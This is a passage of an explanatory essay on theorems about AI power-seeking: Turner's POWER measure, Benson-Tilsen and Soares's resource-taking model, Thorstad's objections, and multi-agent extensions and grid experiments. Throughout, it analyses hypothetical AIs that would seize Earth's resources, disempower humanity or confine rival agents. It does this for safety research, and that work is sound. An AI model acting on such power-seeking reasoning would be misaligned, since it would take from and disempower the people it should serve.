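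Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. They reply that such an AI would still have reason to take Earth's resources if they yield more than collecting them uses up. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million. The result depends on that condition, and an owner who resists makes it harder to meet. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes the same condition in its summary of the result.

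### Why taking everything is optimal in the model

Several features of the model make it optimal to take nearly everything. One is that extra resources can never hurt the agent, because it can leave them in the pool, where storing and guarding them uses no resources. But in a game, more options can make a player worse off, because other players respond to those options.

Regions also do not react to what happens elsewhere, because a region's next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. The model can include a fixed defence, such as a minefield that destroys whatever lands, but if the agent strips region 3, nobody in region 4 arms in response.

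The agent also knows exactly what each action will do, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge more or less amounts to omniscience. Nobody takes resources back from the agent, so the resources it collects last until it uses them. Because only the final state counts, the agent can gather energy for as long as it likes before improving anything. In Thorstad's restatement of the model, however, utility builds up at every time step, so the agent forgoes some utility while it delays.

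These features matter in the row of ten, where holding a region adds 1 and claiming it costs 0.1. If A knows that it will keep region 6, claiming it is worth 0.9. If B will retake it with probability 0.95, claiming it is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and A should leave it alone. A slightly richer model could include that probability. But B's decision to retake the region may depend on what B expects A to do, so A cannot treat 0.95 as fixed.

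### Trade, force and prediction

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, trading with a region and plundering it are two ways to obtain resources, and an agent that is indifferent to the region picks whichever yields more on balance. This is their reply to some writers who had argued that powerful AIs would behave well because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Suppose trade brings in a net 5 units, while seizure brings in 12 and uses up 4. The agent seizes the resources for a net gain of 8. If the owners can make seizure use up 9 units, the agent gains only 3 by force, so it trades.

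They conclude that we can expect trade only if the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it had what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate the world, it would use force unless it had some incentive not to. They reach this conclusion by applying the model, and trade does not appear in any of the three theorems. The model also treats the resources the agent would give up in trade, or spend on seizure, as fixed. Real owners decide how much to offer and how heavily to arm, partly by guessing what the agent will do. The resources lost in a fight between equals need a separate analysis.

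Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent, A, has general methods for predicting the results of its actions in a region, whether or not anyone else is there. Prediction is easy if another agent, B, always guards region 5, because A can treat B like a minefield. It is much harder if B guards whichever region it expects A to attack, since A then has to predict what B expects A to do.

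*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies to explain the problem. One player wins if the two make the same choice, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose A must land in region 5 or region 6, and B can guard only one of them. B wins if it guards the region where A lands, and otherwise A wins. Each runs a deterministic program and knows the other's program. If A is going to land in region 5, B can work this out and will guard region 5. But A can work that out too, so it will land in region 6 instead. The same reasoning rules out region 6, so A and B cannot both predict each other perfectly. More computing power doesn't help, because if each program simulates the other, each simulation contains a further simulation and neither program ever finishes.

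Their solution is an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. An agent can ask it whether the probability that a program will produce a given output is above or below some threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle can answer at random, which lets it answer questions about programs that consult it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use such an oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium. In the landing game, A and B each choose between the regions with equal probability, and A succeeds half the time.

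Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest this framework as a starting point for adding rivals to their model. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The game between the two mining companies described earlier has three. If the companies consulted different oracles, both might send a ship and lose money. Two civilisations that have never been in contact have no obvious reason to rely on the same oracle.

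They might instead learn to predict each other from experience. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible. An agent that updates its beliefs on the evidence can learn to predict its opponents if its initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the opponents' actual strategies positive probability. This is difficult to arrange for all the players at once, because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and earlier researchers had proved several impossibility results.

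Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that avoids the problem. The set contains every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best strategies for agents who hold any reasonable beliefs about which strategies in the set their opponents are using. If such agents play a known game repeatedly, they approach a point where none of them could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but there is no way to tell how close it has come.

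In principle, agents can therefore hold consistent beliefs about one another. But learning takes many rounds of interaction, and two expanding civilisations that meet after a billion years of travel may get only one.

### Thorstad's objections

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts that an agent will strip a region it cares nothing about, but he finds this unsurprising. He compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, since he cares little about their welfare. The harder case is an agent that does care about humanity. Thorstad grants that this agent would sometimes use humanity's resources to benefit other regions, as most decision-makers sometimes should. His objection is again one of degree, since the theorems don't show that the transfer would be large enough to disempower humanity.

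A defender can reply that the theorems were never meant to be surprising. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, and the people they were answering did expect indifferent AIs to leave humanity alone. Thorstad is right about the size of the transfer, since a single bucket of fuel satisfies the theorems. The best argument for a larger transfer uses the condition in Theorem 3. The agent's concern for a region is limited to Δ, but resources taken early could be used to expand into many other regions and so be worth far more than Δ. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad calls an AI misaligned by "rapid swamping" if achievable progress on its other goals could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks the claim that AIs will be this misaligned needs its own argument.

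In the Bit Universe, someone also has to choose the weights. Thorstad points out that human designers could easily give their own region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. But the weight only multiplies the number of 1s. People who want the pattern 0110 gain nothing from an agent that strongly prefers to give them 1111, so the designers would also have to specify correctly what the agent should value about the region.

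He calls the agent amoral because it doesn't respond to moral reasons against taking from others. A more moral agent might refuse the trade-offs if they are wrong, and if they aren't, the result may not be a catastrophe. The theorems do leave out agents that object to seizure itself. Tarsney accepts that agents with a strong enough aversion to seeking power may not seek it, so no theorem can guarantee that every agent will. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance.

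Thorstad also thinks the model treats the agent as a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as counting bits. Philosophers have proposed many ways to resist harmful trade-offs, and a sophisticated agent could adopt them. But an agent can understand a moral principle without wanting to follow it. The theorems also allow the agent's preferences about each region to be arbitrarily complex, although they require the agent to add up the values it assigns to the regions.

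If understanding isn't enough, designers could try to build in some resistance. Thorstad suggests multiplying the utility of each act by the probability γ that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic, or by γ<sup>2</sup>. This works only if the stakes are not too high. Suppose a dangerous act is worth 100, its γ is 0.1, and the alternative is a harmless act worth 5. Multiplying by γ gives 10, so the agent still chooses the dangerous act. Multiplying by γ<sup>2</sup> gives 1, so it doesn't. But if the dangerous act is worth 1,000, multiplying by γ<sup>2</sup> gives 10, and the agent chooses it again. Thorstad also suggests ignoring any act for which γ is below a fixed threshold. High stakes cannot override this rule, but it relies on the agent estimating γ accurately.

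He also mentions risk aversion and an upper limit on utility. Neither would necessarily change which plan the agent prefers in the regional model. The agent knows the outcome of every plan, so its attitude to risk is irrelevant. A limit that total utility approaches but never reaches leaves the ranking of plans the same. Both could matter if a rival might fight back, because the agent would then be choosing between plans with uncertain outcomes.

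## At which step do the proofs fail when others respond?

Uncertainty about whether a rival will fight back doesn't by itself undermine the theorems about keeping options open, because an MDP can include chance. It can even include a rival that reacts to everything the agent does, as long as the rival's way of reacting never changes. Problems arise when the rival's behaviour depends on something the model keeps separate from the environment, such as the agent's goal or whole policy.

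### Rivals with fixed strategies

Expander A can treat a rival, B, that always guards the same region like a minefield. A can do the same if B guards at random. If B guards region 6 in a random 30% of years, A can plan around a 0.7 chance of landing there. If B follows a rule for retaliating, such as retaking region 5 whenever A lands in region 6, A counts the loss of region 5 among the consequences of landing.

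*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a general version of this reduction. In the paper, several agents share an environment. Each agent's *subjective environment* combines the shared environment with the other agents' policies, averaging over whatever that agent cannot see. This is an ordinary single-agent environment.

It is also an MDP if B's choices depend only on the current state. Let π<sub>B</sub>(b | s) be the probability that B makes move b in state s. The probability that A's action a leads from state s to state s′ is then

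P(s′ | s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> π<sub>B</sub>(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum weights each possible result by the probability that B makes the move that leads to it. If B remembers past events, A can treat B's memory as part of the state, as long as the memory is finite and A can observe it. If A can't observe it, the theorems don't apply, because Turner and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work.

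The theorems therefore still hold, but we have to count an agent's options after including its rivals' moves. In the spacecraft example, if a rival's patrols made the outcome of every landing in the large system uncertain, that system would no longer contain a copy of the small one, just as when landings were unreliable. The regional model is more fragile because it cannot represent a rival that retakes region 5 when A lands in region 6.

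The reduction also uses B's actual strategy, whether or not A knows it. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play Matching Pennies repeatedly without knowing the rules. The first agent wins when the pennies differ, and it always plays heads. The second repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the first wins only a third of the rounds. The first could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern, but it starts out almost certain that any change would bring zero reward forever, so it never tries. An expander with a similar belief about crossing a border might never discover that its neighbour was harmless.

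B may be optimising too, so each side's environment depends on the other's policy. If both use a reflective oracle, they can still reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each faces an ordinary decision problem. But changing A's goal may change the equilibrium, which matters for any argument that counts goals.

### Rivals who predict the agent's policy

In Turner and colleagues' model, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on what the agent would have done in other states or how likely it was to act differently in this one. A rival could know both if it had read the agent's code or dealt with similar agents before.

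*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions whose outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy. In one example, a self-driving car is tested by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and the trial would probably favour careful driving. But once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may cut them off more often, which would make careful driving slower and reduce its safety benefits.

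The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In Bell and colleagues' version, an open box contains a reward of 5 and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the closed box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the closed one. Yet an agent that always takes both gets 5, while one that always takes only the closed box gets 10.

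In an MDP, an optimal policy can be built by choosing the best action in each state, given optimal choices later on. Bell and colleagues point out that this principle, the Bellman equation, fails when others respond to the agent's policy. "Acting optimally" then becomes ambiguous. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the prediction has already been made. Judging whole policies instead favours taking one. The two standards agree in an MDP, so the theorems don't depend on which one is used.

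The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate to change which policy is best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that plan for the worst case among a set of hypotheses. In one test, an open box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agents consistently found the best policy as the predictor's accuracy varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. Given these payoffs, the best policy switches from taking both boxes to taking only the closed box at an accuracy of 55%. At that accuracy, taking only the closed box makes the $10 more likely by 10 percentage points, which is worth exactly the $1 in the open box. If enough depends on a rival's prediction, an expander may have to take the rival into account even if the rival predicts only slightly better than chance.

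A predictor can also reverse the result about most goals. The following example does not come from these papers. Suppose the four planets in the spacecraft example have rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 0 in some order. Without a rival, 18 of the 24 possible goals favour the large system, as before. Now suppose a rival in the large system can block one planet there, which it picks at random with the same probabilities as the agent's policy. A blocked agent gets 0. If the agent always aims for the same planet in that system, the rival always blocks it.

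If the planets in the large system are worth 10, 8 and 0, the agent does best by aiming for each of the first two with probability 1/2. The rival blocks its choice half the time, so the expected reward is 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 8 = 4.5. Planet 1 is worth 6 in this case, so the agent prefers it. The agent also prefers planet 1 when that planet is worth 8 or 10. The large system is still better under only the six goals that give planet 1 a reward of 0, so the small system is now better under 18 of the 24.

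The proof fails where it assumes that the large system contains a copy of the small one. It could still pair goals if it compared complete policies, together with the rival's response to each. But no policy in the large system guarantees a landing, as the small system does.

Prediction also widens the gap between optimal agents and trained ones. Bell and colleagues study learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate, such an algorithm can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best *given that policy*. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes for a reward of 5, although taking one box would earn 10. Theorems about optimal policies may therefore not describe what these algorithms learn to do when rivals can predict them well.

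### Options that provoke an attack

Extra options can also hurt an agent whose rivals cannot read its policy, because rivals may respond to an option the agent has, even if the agent never uses it.

The row of ten regions illustrates this, though again the example is not taken from a published model. Each region is worth 1 to whoever holds it, ignoring what is spent to claim it. If A has no way to cross the middle, A and B get 5 each. If A built ships that can cross, it would take three of B's regions, leaving A with 8 and B with 2. But B can see the ships being built and strike first. The war destroys so much that each side ends up with the equivalent of 3 regions.

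A's best choice depends on how B would respond. Once A begins to build the ships, B gets 2 by waiting and 3 by striking, so B strikes. A therefore gets 3 if it builds and 5 if it doesn't. A does better without the ships, although they would be useful if B stayed passive.

The result reverses if striking gives B less than 2. If a strike would leave B with only 1, for instance, B waits and A gets 8 by building. So A does better without the ships only if B is strong enough to gain from striking first. If A is unsure how strong B is and thinks B will strike with probability q, building has an expected payoff of 3q + 8(1 − q), which is more than 5 only if q is below 0.6.

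A's inability to make a believable promise matters just as much. If B were sure A would never use the ships, it would expect to keep its 5 regions and have no reason to strike. But once A has the ships, it gets 8 by crossing and 5 by keeping its word, so B has no reason to trust A.

None of this contradicts a theorem. "Strike if A builds and otherwise wait" is a fixed strategy, so A faces an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy is not to build. It would be a mistake to work out A's options by assuming that B will keep waiting. The ships would then add regions 6 to 8 to what A can have, but with B's response included, they reduce it from 5 regions to 3. Whether an acquisition keeps options open therefore depends on how others respond to it.

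### Schelling on giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that having fewer options can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He adds that qualities such as wealth and military strength are often disadvantages in bargaining.

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some of his own choices worse, but only if the seller knows about the bet. Schelling writes that otherwise the buyer has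 given up flexibility and gained nothing.

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In a later chapter, Schelling (1980) analyses commitments formally, using tables of both players' payoffs for each pair of choices. He represents a commitment as a penalty that a player subtracts from his own payoffs for every action except the promised one. The penalty has to be large enough to change what he would do. In one game it must be greater than 2, because a smaller penalty leaves the player's best response the same and the other player knows it.

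The same method shows how A could keep its ships without provoking B. A gains 3 by crossing, since it gets 8 instead of 5. If A could arrange to lose more than 3 whenever it crossed, and B could verify this, B would have no reason to strike. Giving up the ships and accepting the penalty both work by removing A's temptation to cross. Unlike the house buyer, who limits himself to force a concession, A does so to reassure B.

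Reassurance is central to Schelling's chapter on surprise attack. It begins with an armed homeowner and an armed burglar, each of whom might shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling then considers two countries whose warning systems sometimes register a seagull as an attacking plane. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to cause a war by accident. If one country seems more likely to attack, the other has a reason to make its system more sensitive, which can make both countries more dangerous.

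In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each country and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack brings the attacker a gain and the victim an equal loss. If the countries are identical, these gains and losses cancel on average, so each country's expected payoff is the probability that neither attacks. Suppose each has a 10% chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to false alarms. With no warning systems, the chance of peace is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each country has a warning system with a separate 10% chance of making it attack because of a false alarm, the chance of peace falls to 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. Schelling concludes that if the two countries had to have the same system, they would do best to have none.

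They may not manage this, because each country still wants protection for itself and cannot easily check how the other has set its alarms. A would have the same problem if B could not see whether A was building ships. Suppose a strike leaves both sides with 3 whether or not A has ships. Building them then makes no difference to A if B strikes, and benefits A if B waits. B therefore expects A to build, so it strikes, and both end up with 3. A gets 5 by holding back only if B can see that it is doing so. That may be hard over interstellar distances, because B's view of A is always out of date.

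Later work on POWER mostly leaves these effects aside. In a comment on Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Turner mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner calls this an intriguing problem but considers it out of scope. The case where both drivers can do this raises a separate question about races to commit.

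Myerson (2009) observes that Schelling taught through specific examples rather than general mathematical theories. One example is enough to refute the claim that extra options never hurt, but it doesn't show how often they hurt. That depends on how well rivals can see an acquisition and what they can gain by acting on it.

### Rivals who respond to goals

In the ten-region example, B has reason to strike because A wants more regions. If A needed only five and B knew it, A could build the same ships without alarming B. A rival that knows what each agent wants may therefore treat two agents differently even when they have the same abilities and take the same actions.

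A rival that reacts to what the agent wants undermines the step in which Turner and colleagues give each goal a partner by swapping rewards between states. That step assumes the swap changes only what the agent wants. With such a rival, the swap also changes the environment, and the partner may no longer favour the large system. Tarsney's results rely on a similar assumption that chance events in his decision trees have the same probabilities whatever the agent's utility function is.

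In an invented example, the four planets have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 possible goals. A rival occupies the large system and knows every visitor's goal. It turns away any agent whose favourite planet is there, leaving that agent with 0, and admits everyone else. The table shows the results for the 24 goals.

| Reward of planet 1 | Number of goals | Best choice without the rival | Best choice with the rival |
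|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Small system | Small system |
| 5 | 6 | Large system | Small system |
| 2 | 6 | Large system | Small system |
| 0 | 6 | Large system | Either |

The rival admits only the agents who prefer planet 1 anyway. Each agent still faces an ordinary MDP, but agents with different goals face different MDPs. Without the rival, 18 goals favour the large system, but once it is present, none strictly favours that system and 18 favour the small one. A rival that stayed out of the large system and turned away everyone who wanted planet 1 would have the opposite effect, and all 24 goals would favour the large system.

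The proof still works when rivals respond to an agent's goal, if one condition holds for every goal. With the rivals' responses included, an agent with the partner goal must be able to do, in the large system, a relabelled version of everything the original agent can do in the small one. A rival that cannot tell goals apart creates no new difficulty here, though it may still remove the relabelled copy in other ways.

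Whether the proofs hold therefore depends largely on how B learns what A wants. If B can judge only by A's past actions, its response is a fixed reaction to those actions, and A can treat it as part of the environment. Even with threatening goals, A could then avoid a hostile response by behaving like a harmless agent. But if B learns A's goal another way, such as from A's design or from the civilisation that built it, A cannot avoid B's response by behaving differently. The same problem arises in a Nash equilibrium if the players know one another's goals, because changing A's goal can change what everyone else does.

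### Which conclusions survive

The theorems remain true of the environments they describe, but we can conclude less from them about an agent in a universe with rivals.

| Claim | Status when rivals respond | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents tend to keep options open when their rivals' strategies are fixed and independent of the agent's policy and goal | Stands | The larger set of options still contains a copy of the smaller one after we include the rivals' moves |
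| Extra options never make an agent worse off | Refuted as a general claim | No rival changes its behaviour because of the option |
| Keeping options open is optimal for most goals | Conditional | Every partner goal keeps a relabelled copy of the original options, even if rivals respond to policies or goals |
| Optimal agents take nearly everything useful from regions they don't value | Conditional | Taking resources in one region does not provoke losses there or elsewhere that outweigh the gain |

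The first row follows from Leike and colleagues' reduction, and Schelling's examples support the second. The conditions in the last two rows are inferences from how the proofs work, not published theorems.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture that very patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others is still unproved. In the ten-region example, a patient agent does better without the means to take more, but one example cannot refute a claim about a tendency. Thorstad considers the defence that an agent needs resources partly to stop others from closing off its options. He cites Gallow's reply that disempowering humans could itself close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Which effect is larger depends on who the others are. An agent that removes a trading partner loses whatever the two could have done together, but it may gain options by removing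 an armed rival, if it survives the attempt.

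## How is power measured when several agents compete?

We need a measure of power that takes rivals into account to tell whether an agent gains or loses power by removing one. Turner and colleagues' POWER averages how well one agent could do across many possible goals, but when a second agent is present, how well the first could do depends on what the second does. Stavrianos, who worked on this problem with Turner in 2021, gives the example of someone who wants a team project to turn out a certain way. That person can expect to get much of what they want if their teammates follow instructions, but very little if the teammates sabotage the work.

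### POWER when the others' strategies are fixed

Stavrianos and Turner choose a strategy for every player and then ask how well each one could do if the others kept to theirs. At the start of the game, each player receives a *type*, which determines its goal. All the players then act at the same time. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have, and it can include random choices. If σ stands for the whole set of strategies, player i's POWER is

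POWER(i, σ) = E[max<sub>a</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>, a, σ<sub>−i</sub>)]

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the reward player i can expect if it has type t<sub>i</sub> and takes action a while the others follow their strategies, σ<sub>−i</sub>. The formula finds the best action for each type and averages the resulting rewards over types. For example, suppose expander A is equally likely to want ore or ice. B guards the ore, so A can expect at most 4 if it wants ore but 8 if it wants ice. A's POWER is the average, 6. A's own strategy doesn't affect this number, because POWER measures what A could achieve by taking the best action for each type.

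Turner first thought of power as the ability to get one's way despite everyone else's best efforts to prevent it. This assumes that the others care only about thwarting A. Measuring A's power against a fixed set of strategies for the others allows for anything from sabotage to obedience. But the researcher Adam Shimi pointed out in a comment on the work that someone then has to work out what the others will do.

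### Total POWER in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem covers *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, so one player can gain only if another loses. According to the theorem, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares each player's POWER with the reward it expects from the strategy it is using. For any goal, the best action is worth at least as much as whatever the strategy selects. The difference, which we can call the player's *missed reward*, is therefore never negative. The rewards that the players expect from their strategies add up to c, because rewards add up to c in every outcome. Therefore:

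total POWER = c + total missed reward

Missed reward is never negative, so total POWER is at least c. It equals c only if no player misses any reward. In that case, each player already plays a best response for every goal it might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in this kind of game.

In an invented example, A and B fight over ten regions. A can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and B can guard only one. If A picks the unguarded pass, A gets 8 regions and B gets 2. If A picks the guarded pass, A gets 4 and B gets 6. In the table, "random" means choosing each pass with probability 1/2.

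| A attacks | B guards | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| North | Random | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| North | North | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| North | South | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The first row is the equilibrium. In the second row, B could get 6 by always guarding the north but gets only 4, so the total is 2 above the constant. In the last row, A wins 8 regions while B could have held 6, so the total counts four regions twice. Stavrianos makes the same point with a chess game between two beginners. An expert could take over either side and win, so both sides have the power to win, although only one will.

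### Does power become scarcer as players improve?

Stavrianos reads the theorem as evidence for *power-scarcity*, his term for the principle that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. As agents become more capable, they stop making mistakes that others could exploit, and their total POWER falls towards c. This would fit Turner's earlier conjecture that agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

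The move from the second row of the table to the first follows this pattern. A becomes less predictable, its own POWER stays at 6, and B's falls from 6 to 4. But the theorem fixes the total only at equilibrium, and the total can rise when a player improves before then. If B starts in the second row and switches to always guarding the north, its expected reward rises from 4 to 6. A's POWER also rises, from 6 to 8, because A could now exploit B by attacking in the south, so total POWER increases from 12 to 14.

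Shimi's main objection was that the result is obvious. Not everyone can win a constant-sum game, so if one player does better, the others have less chance of getting what they want. Turner replied that the result had surprised him, because he had wrongly expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. He was also pleased to have proved an intuitive conclusion with a measure that mirrors the one in the single-agent theorems. Shimi became somewhat more enthusiastic after rereading the proof and realising that he had been thinking of POWER as a player's chance of winning.

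Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it odd that total POWER is higher when everyone plays badly, since bad play doesn't make the group better off. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading, because the shares would always add up to the same amount even though total POWER varies. They disagree partly about what "power" should mean. Kokotajlo's concern seems important for predicting conflict, because an expander benefits from a rival's mistakes only if it can notice and exploit them.

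A more serious limitation is that the rewards must add up to c whatever types the players have. This excludes goals that vary independently, because changing A's goal but not B's would change the total. With two players, each one's goal must be the exact opposite of the other's, so a player that knows its own goal also knows its rival's. The single-agent theorems were useful because they covered agents whose goals we don't know. This theorem allows uncertainty about goals only if they remain perfectly opposed, which is a strong assumption about two civilisations that evolved separately.

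Turner later added a warning to the copy of the work on his website that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. He thinks rewards during training shape how an AI behaves but are not necessarily what it wants. The proof still works if f<sub>i</sub> measures whatever the players value.

The definition also leaves out sequential play. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend it to games with many steps, but in this version all players act once, simultaneously. We can treat a complete plan as a single action, but POWER then describes the whole game and cannot show whether A gains or loses power partway through by building ships. POWER also misses gains from committing first, as in Chicken, because they come from changing what the other player does, and POWER is calculated with the other players' strategies fixed.

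### Opposed interests and shared ones

*Common-payoff* games, in which all players receive the same reward, are at the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER is then as high as possible, because everyone wants to help. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats constant-sum and common-payoff games as the limiting cases of a more general relationship between how well the players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

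The suspicion is false for some equilibria. Suppose two allies each build half of a telescope, which works only if both halves are in the same region. A working telescope is worth 10 to each ally in region 3 and 4 in region 7. If both are building in region 7, neither can gain by moving alone, so each has a POWER of 4, although each could have had 10 if both had built in region 3.

A single planner could avoid this mistake. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when all players have identical rewards, choosing everyone's actions together is an ordinary MDP. Its optimal value is the most that any joint policy could achieve. The single-agent theorems can therefore apply to a group of expanders with one goal and one planner, but they don't automatically apply to allies who choose separately.

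Dividing up space is close to a constant-sum game only if the expanders want the same regions, lose nothing by fighting and leave nothing unclaimed. The earlier example of ships that can cross the border breaks the second condition, because B strikes first if it can't see whether A is building them. At an equilibrium, no player can get more reward by changing only its own strategy, so total POWER equals total reward whether or not the game is constant-sum. In this example, the option of building ships reduces that total from 10 to 6, and both sides have less.

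Other cases are even further from a constant-sum game. If A wants energy from stars and B wants to live on planets, both may be able to get most of what they want from the same region. If A and B can never reach each other and care only about what they hold, A's POWER doesn't depend on B. Rivals who can reach each other usually have some opposed interests and some shared ones, such as avoiding a destructive war, so a border may suit both.

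*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one player's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. In one of the paper's games, each player gets 3 by playing openly, but the other could reduce this to 0. Playing defensively guarantees a player 2. If a player subtracts λ times its vulnerability from its reward, open play is worth 3 − 3λ and defensive play is still worth 2, so it prefers defence when λ is above one third. An expanding civilisation that worries about what its neighbour could do might similarly accept less territory that is easier to hold.

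### Harris's experiments

POWER measured at equilibrium depends on which equilibrium is used. In the game between the two mining companies, the first company's POWER is 4 in the equilibrium where it goes alone and 0 in the other two. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that people have fixed beliefs about what others will do. It then measures how many different goals each person could achieve, giving uncertain successes less weight.

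Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, instead let two agents learn in turn. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI, and both move around a grid. H first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policies, and A learns the best response to each of them. They use this order because a powerful AI would probably learn so much faster than people that their behaviour would seem fixed to it.

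Each agent's POWER is how well it does on average from a given pair of positions. At this stage A plays optimally, but H still uses policies it learned before A became capable. H's POWER is therefore what it gets with those policies, whereas under Stavrianos and Turner's definition it would be the best H could do in response to A.

Harris and Suo first tested two agents, H and A, on a 3×3 grid, which has 81 possible pairs of positions. When the agents' goals were independent, the correlation between their POWER across those pairs was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre, where it had the most moves available, and A was in a corner. When both agents had the same goal, the correlation was 1. Between these two cases, the goals needed a correlation of about 0.2 to bring the correlation in POWER up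 to zero. Harris and Suo call the negative correlation between agents with unrelated goals "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

The next experiment used a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells, giving 961 pairs of positions for the two agents. It compared short-sighted agents, which care mostly about the next step, with far-sighted ones. It also tested a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. The agents' goals were independent throughout. The table shows the correlation between their POWER.

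| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed. Adjacent agents each block one of the other's moves, so both do better by keeping apart. In one pair of positions, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 under the rule because A now blocked its way.

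The same rule had a worse effect when the agents were far-sighted. A then had its highest POWER when it was in a position to trap H in the maze's dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared rather suddenly when γ rose above about 0.9. A more patient agent can therefore find an advantage in confining its neighbour that a less patient one would miss, even though neither agent has a goal that directly concerns the other's freedom.

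In the experiments, the agents care about each other's positions because each pair of positions has its own random reward. When A moves, H faces a new set of rewards, even in the version where they can share a cell and A cannot physically interfere. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, neither could affect the other in that version, and the correlation across all the pairs would be exactly zero. So the results are more relevant to expanders that care about what happens in their neighbour's territory, or that can block each other, than to those that care only about their own regions.

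H also never adapts to A. This may be a reasonable model of people facing a much faster AI, but two civilisations that have each had millions of years to prepare would probably anticipate each other. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, not a systematic study. The examples show that unrelated goals can lead to opposed interests in a small world, but not how often this happens in a large one with room to stay apart.

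### Later experiments

*Empowerment* measures how strongly an agent's actions influence its future situation and, unlike POWER, does not refer to goals or rewards. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend it to several agents by treating the other agents' actions as noise that reduces an agent's control. They calculate each agent's empowerment at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could increase its own empowerment by changing only the pattern of actions used to test its influence.

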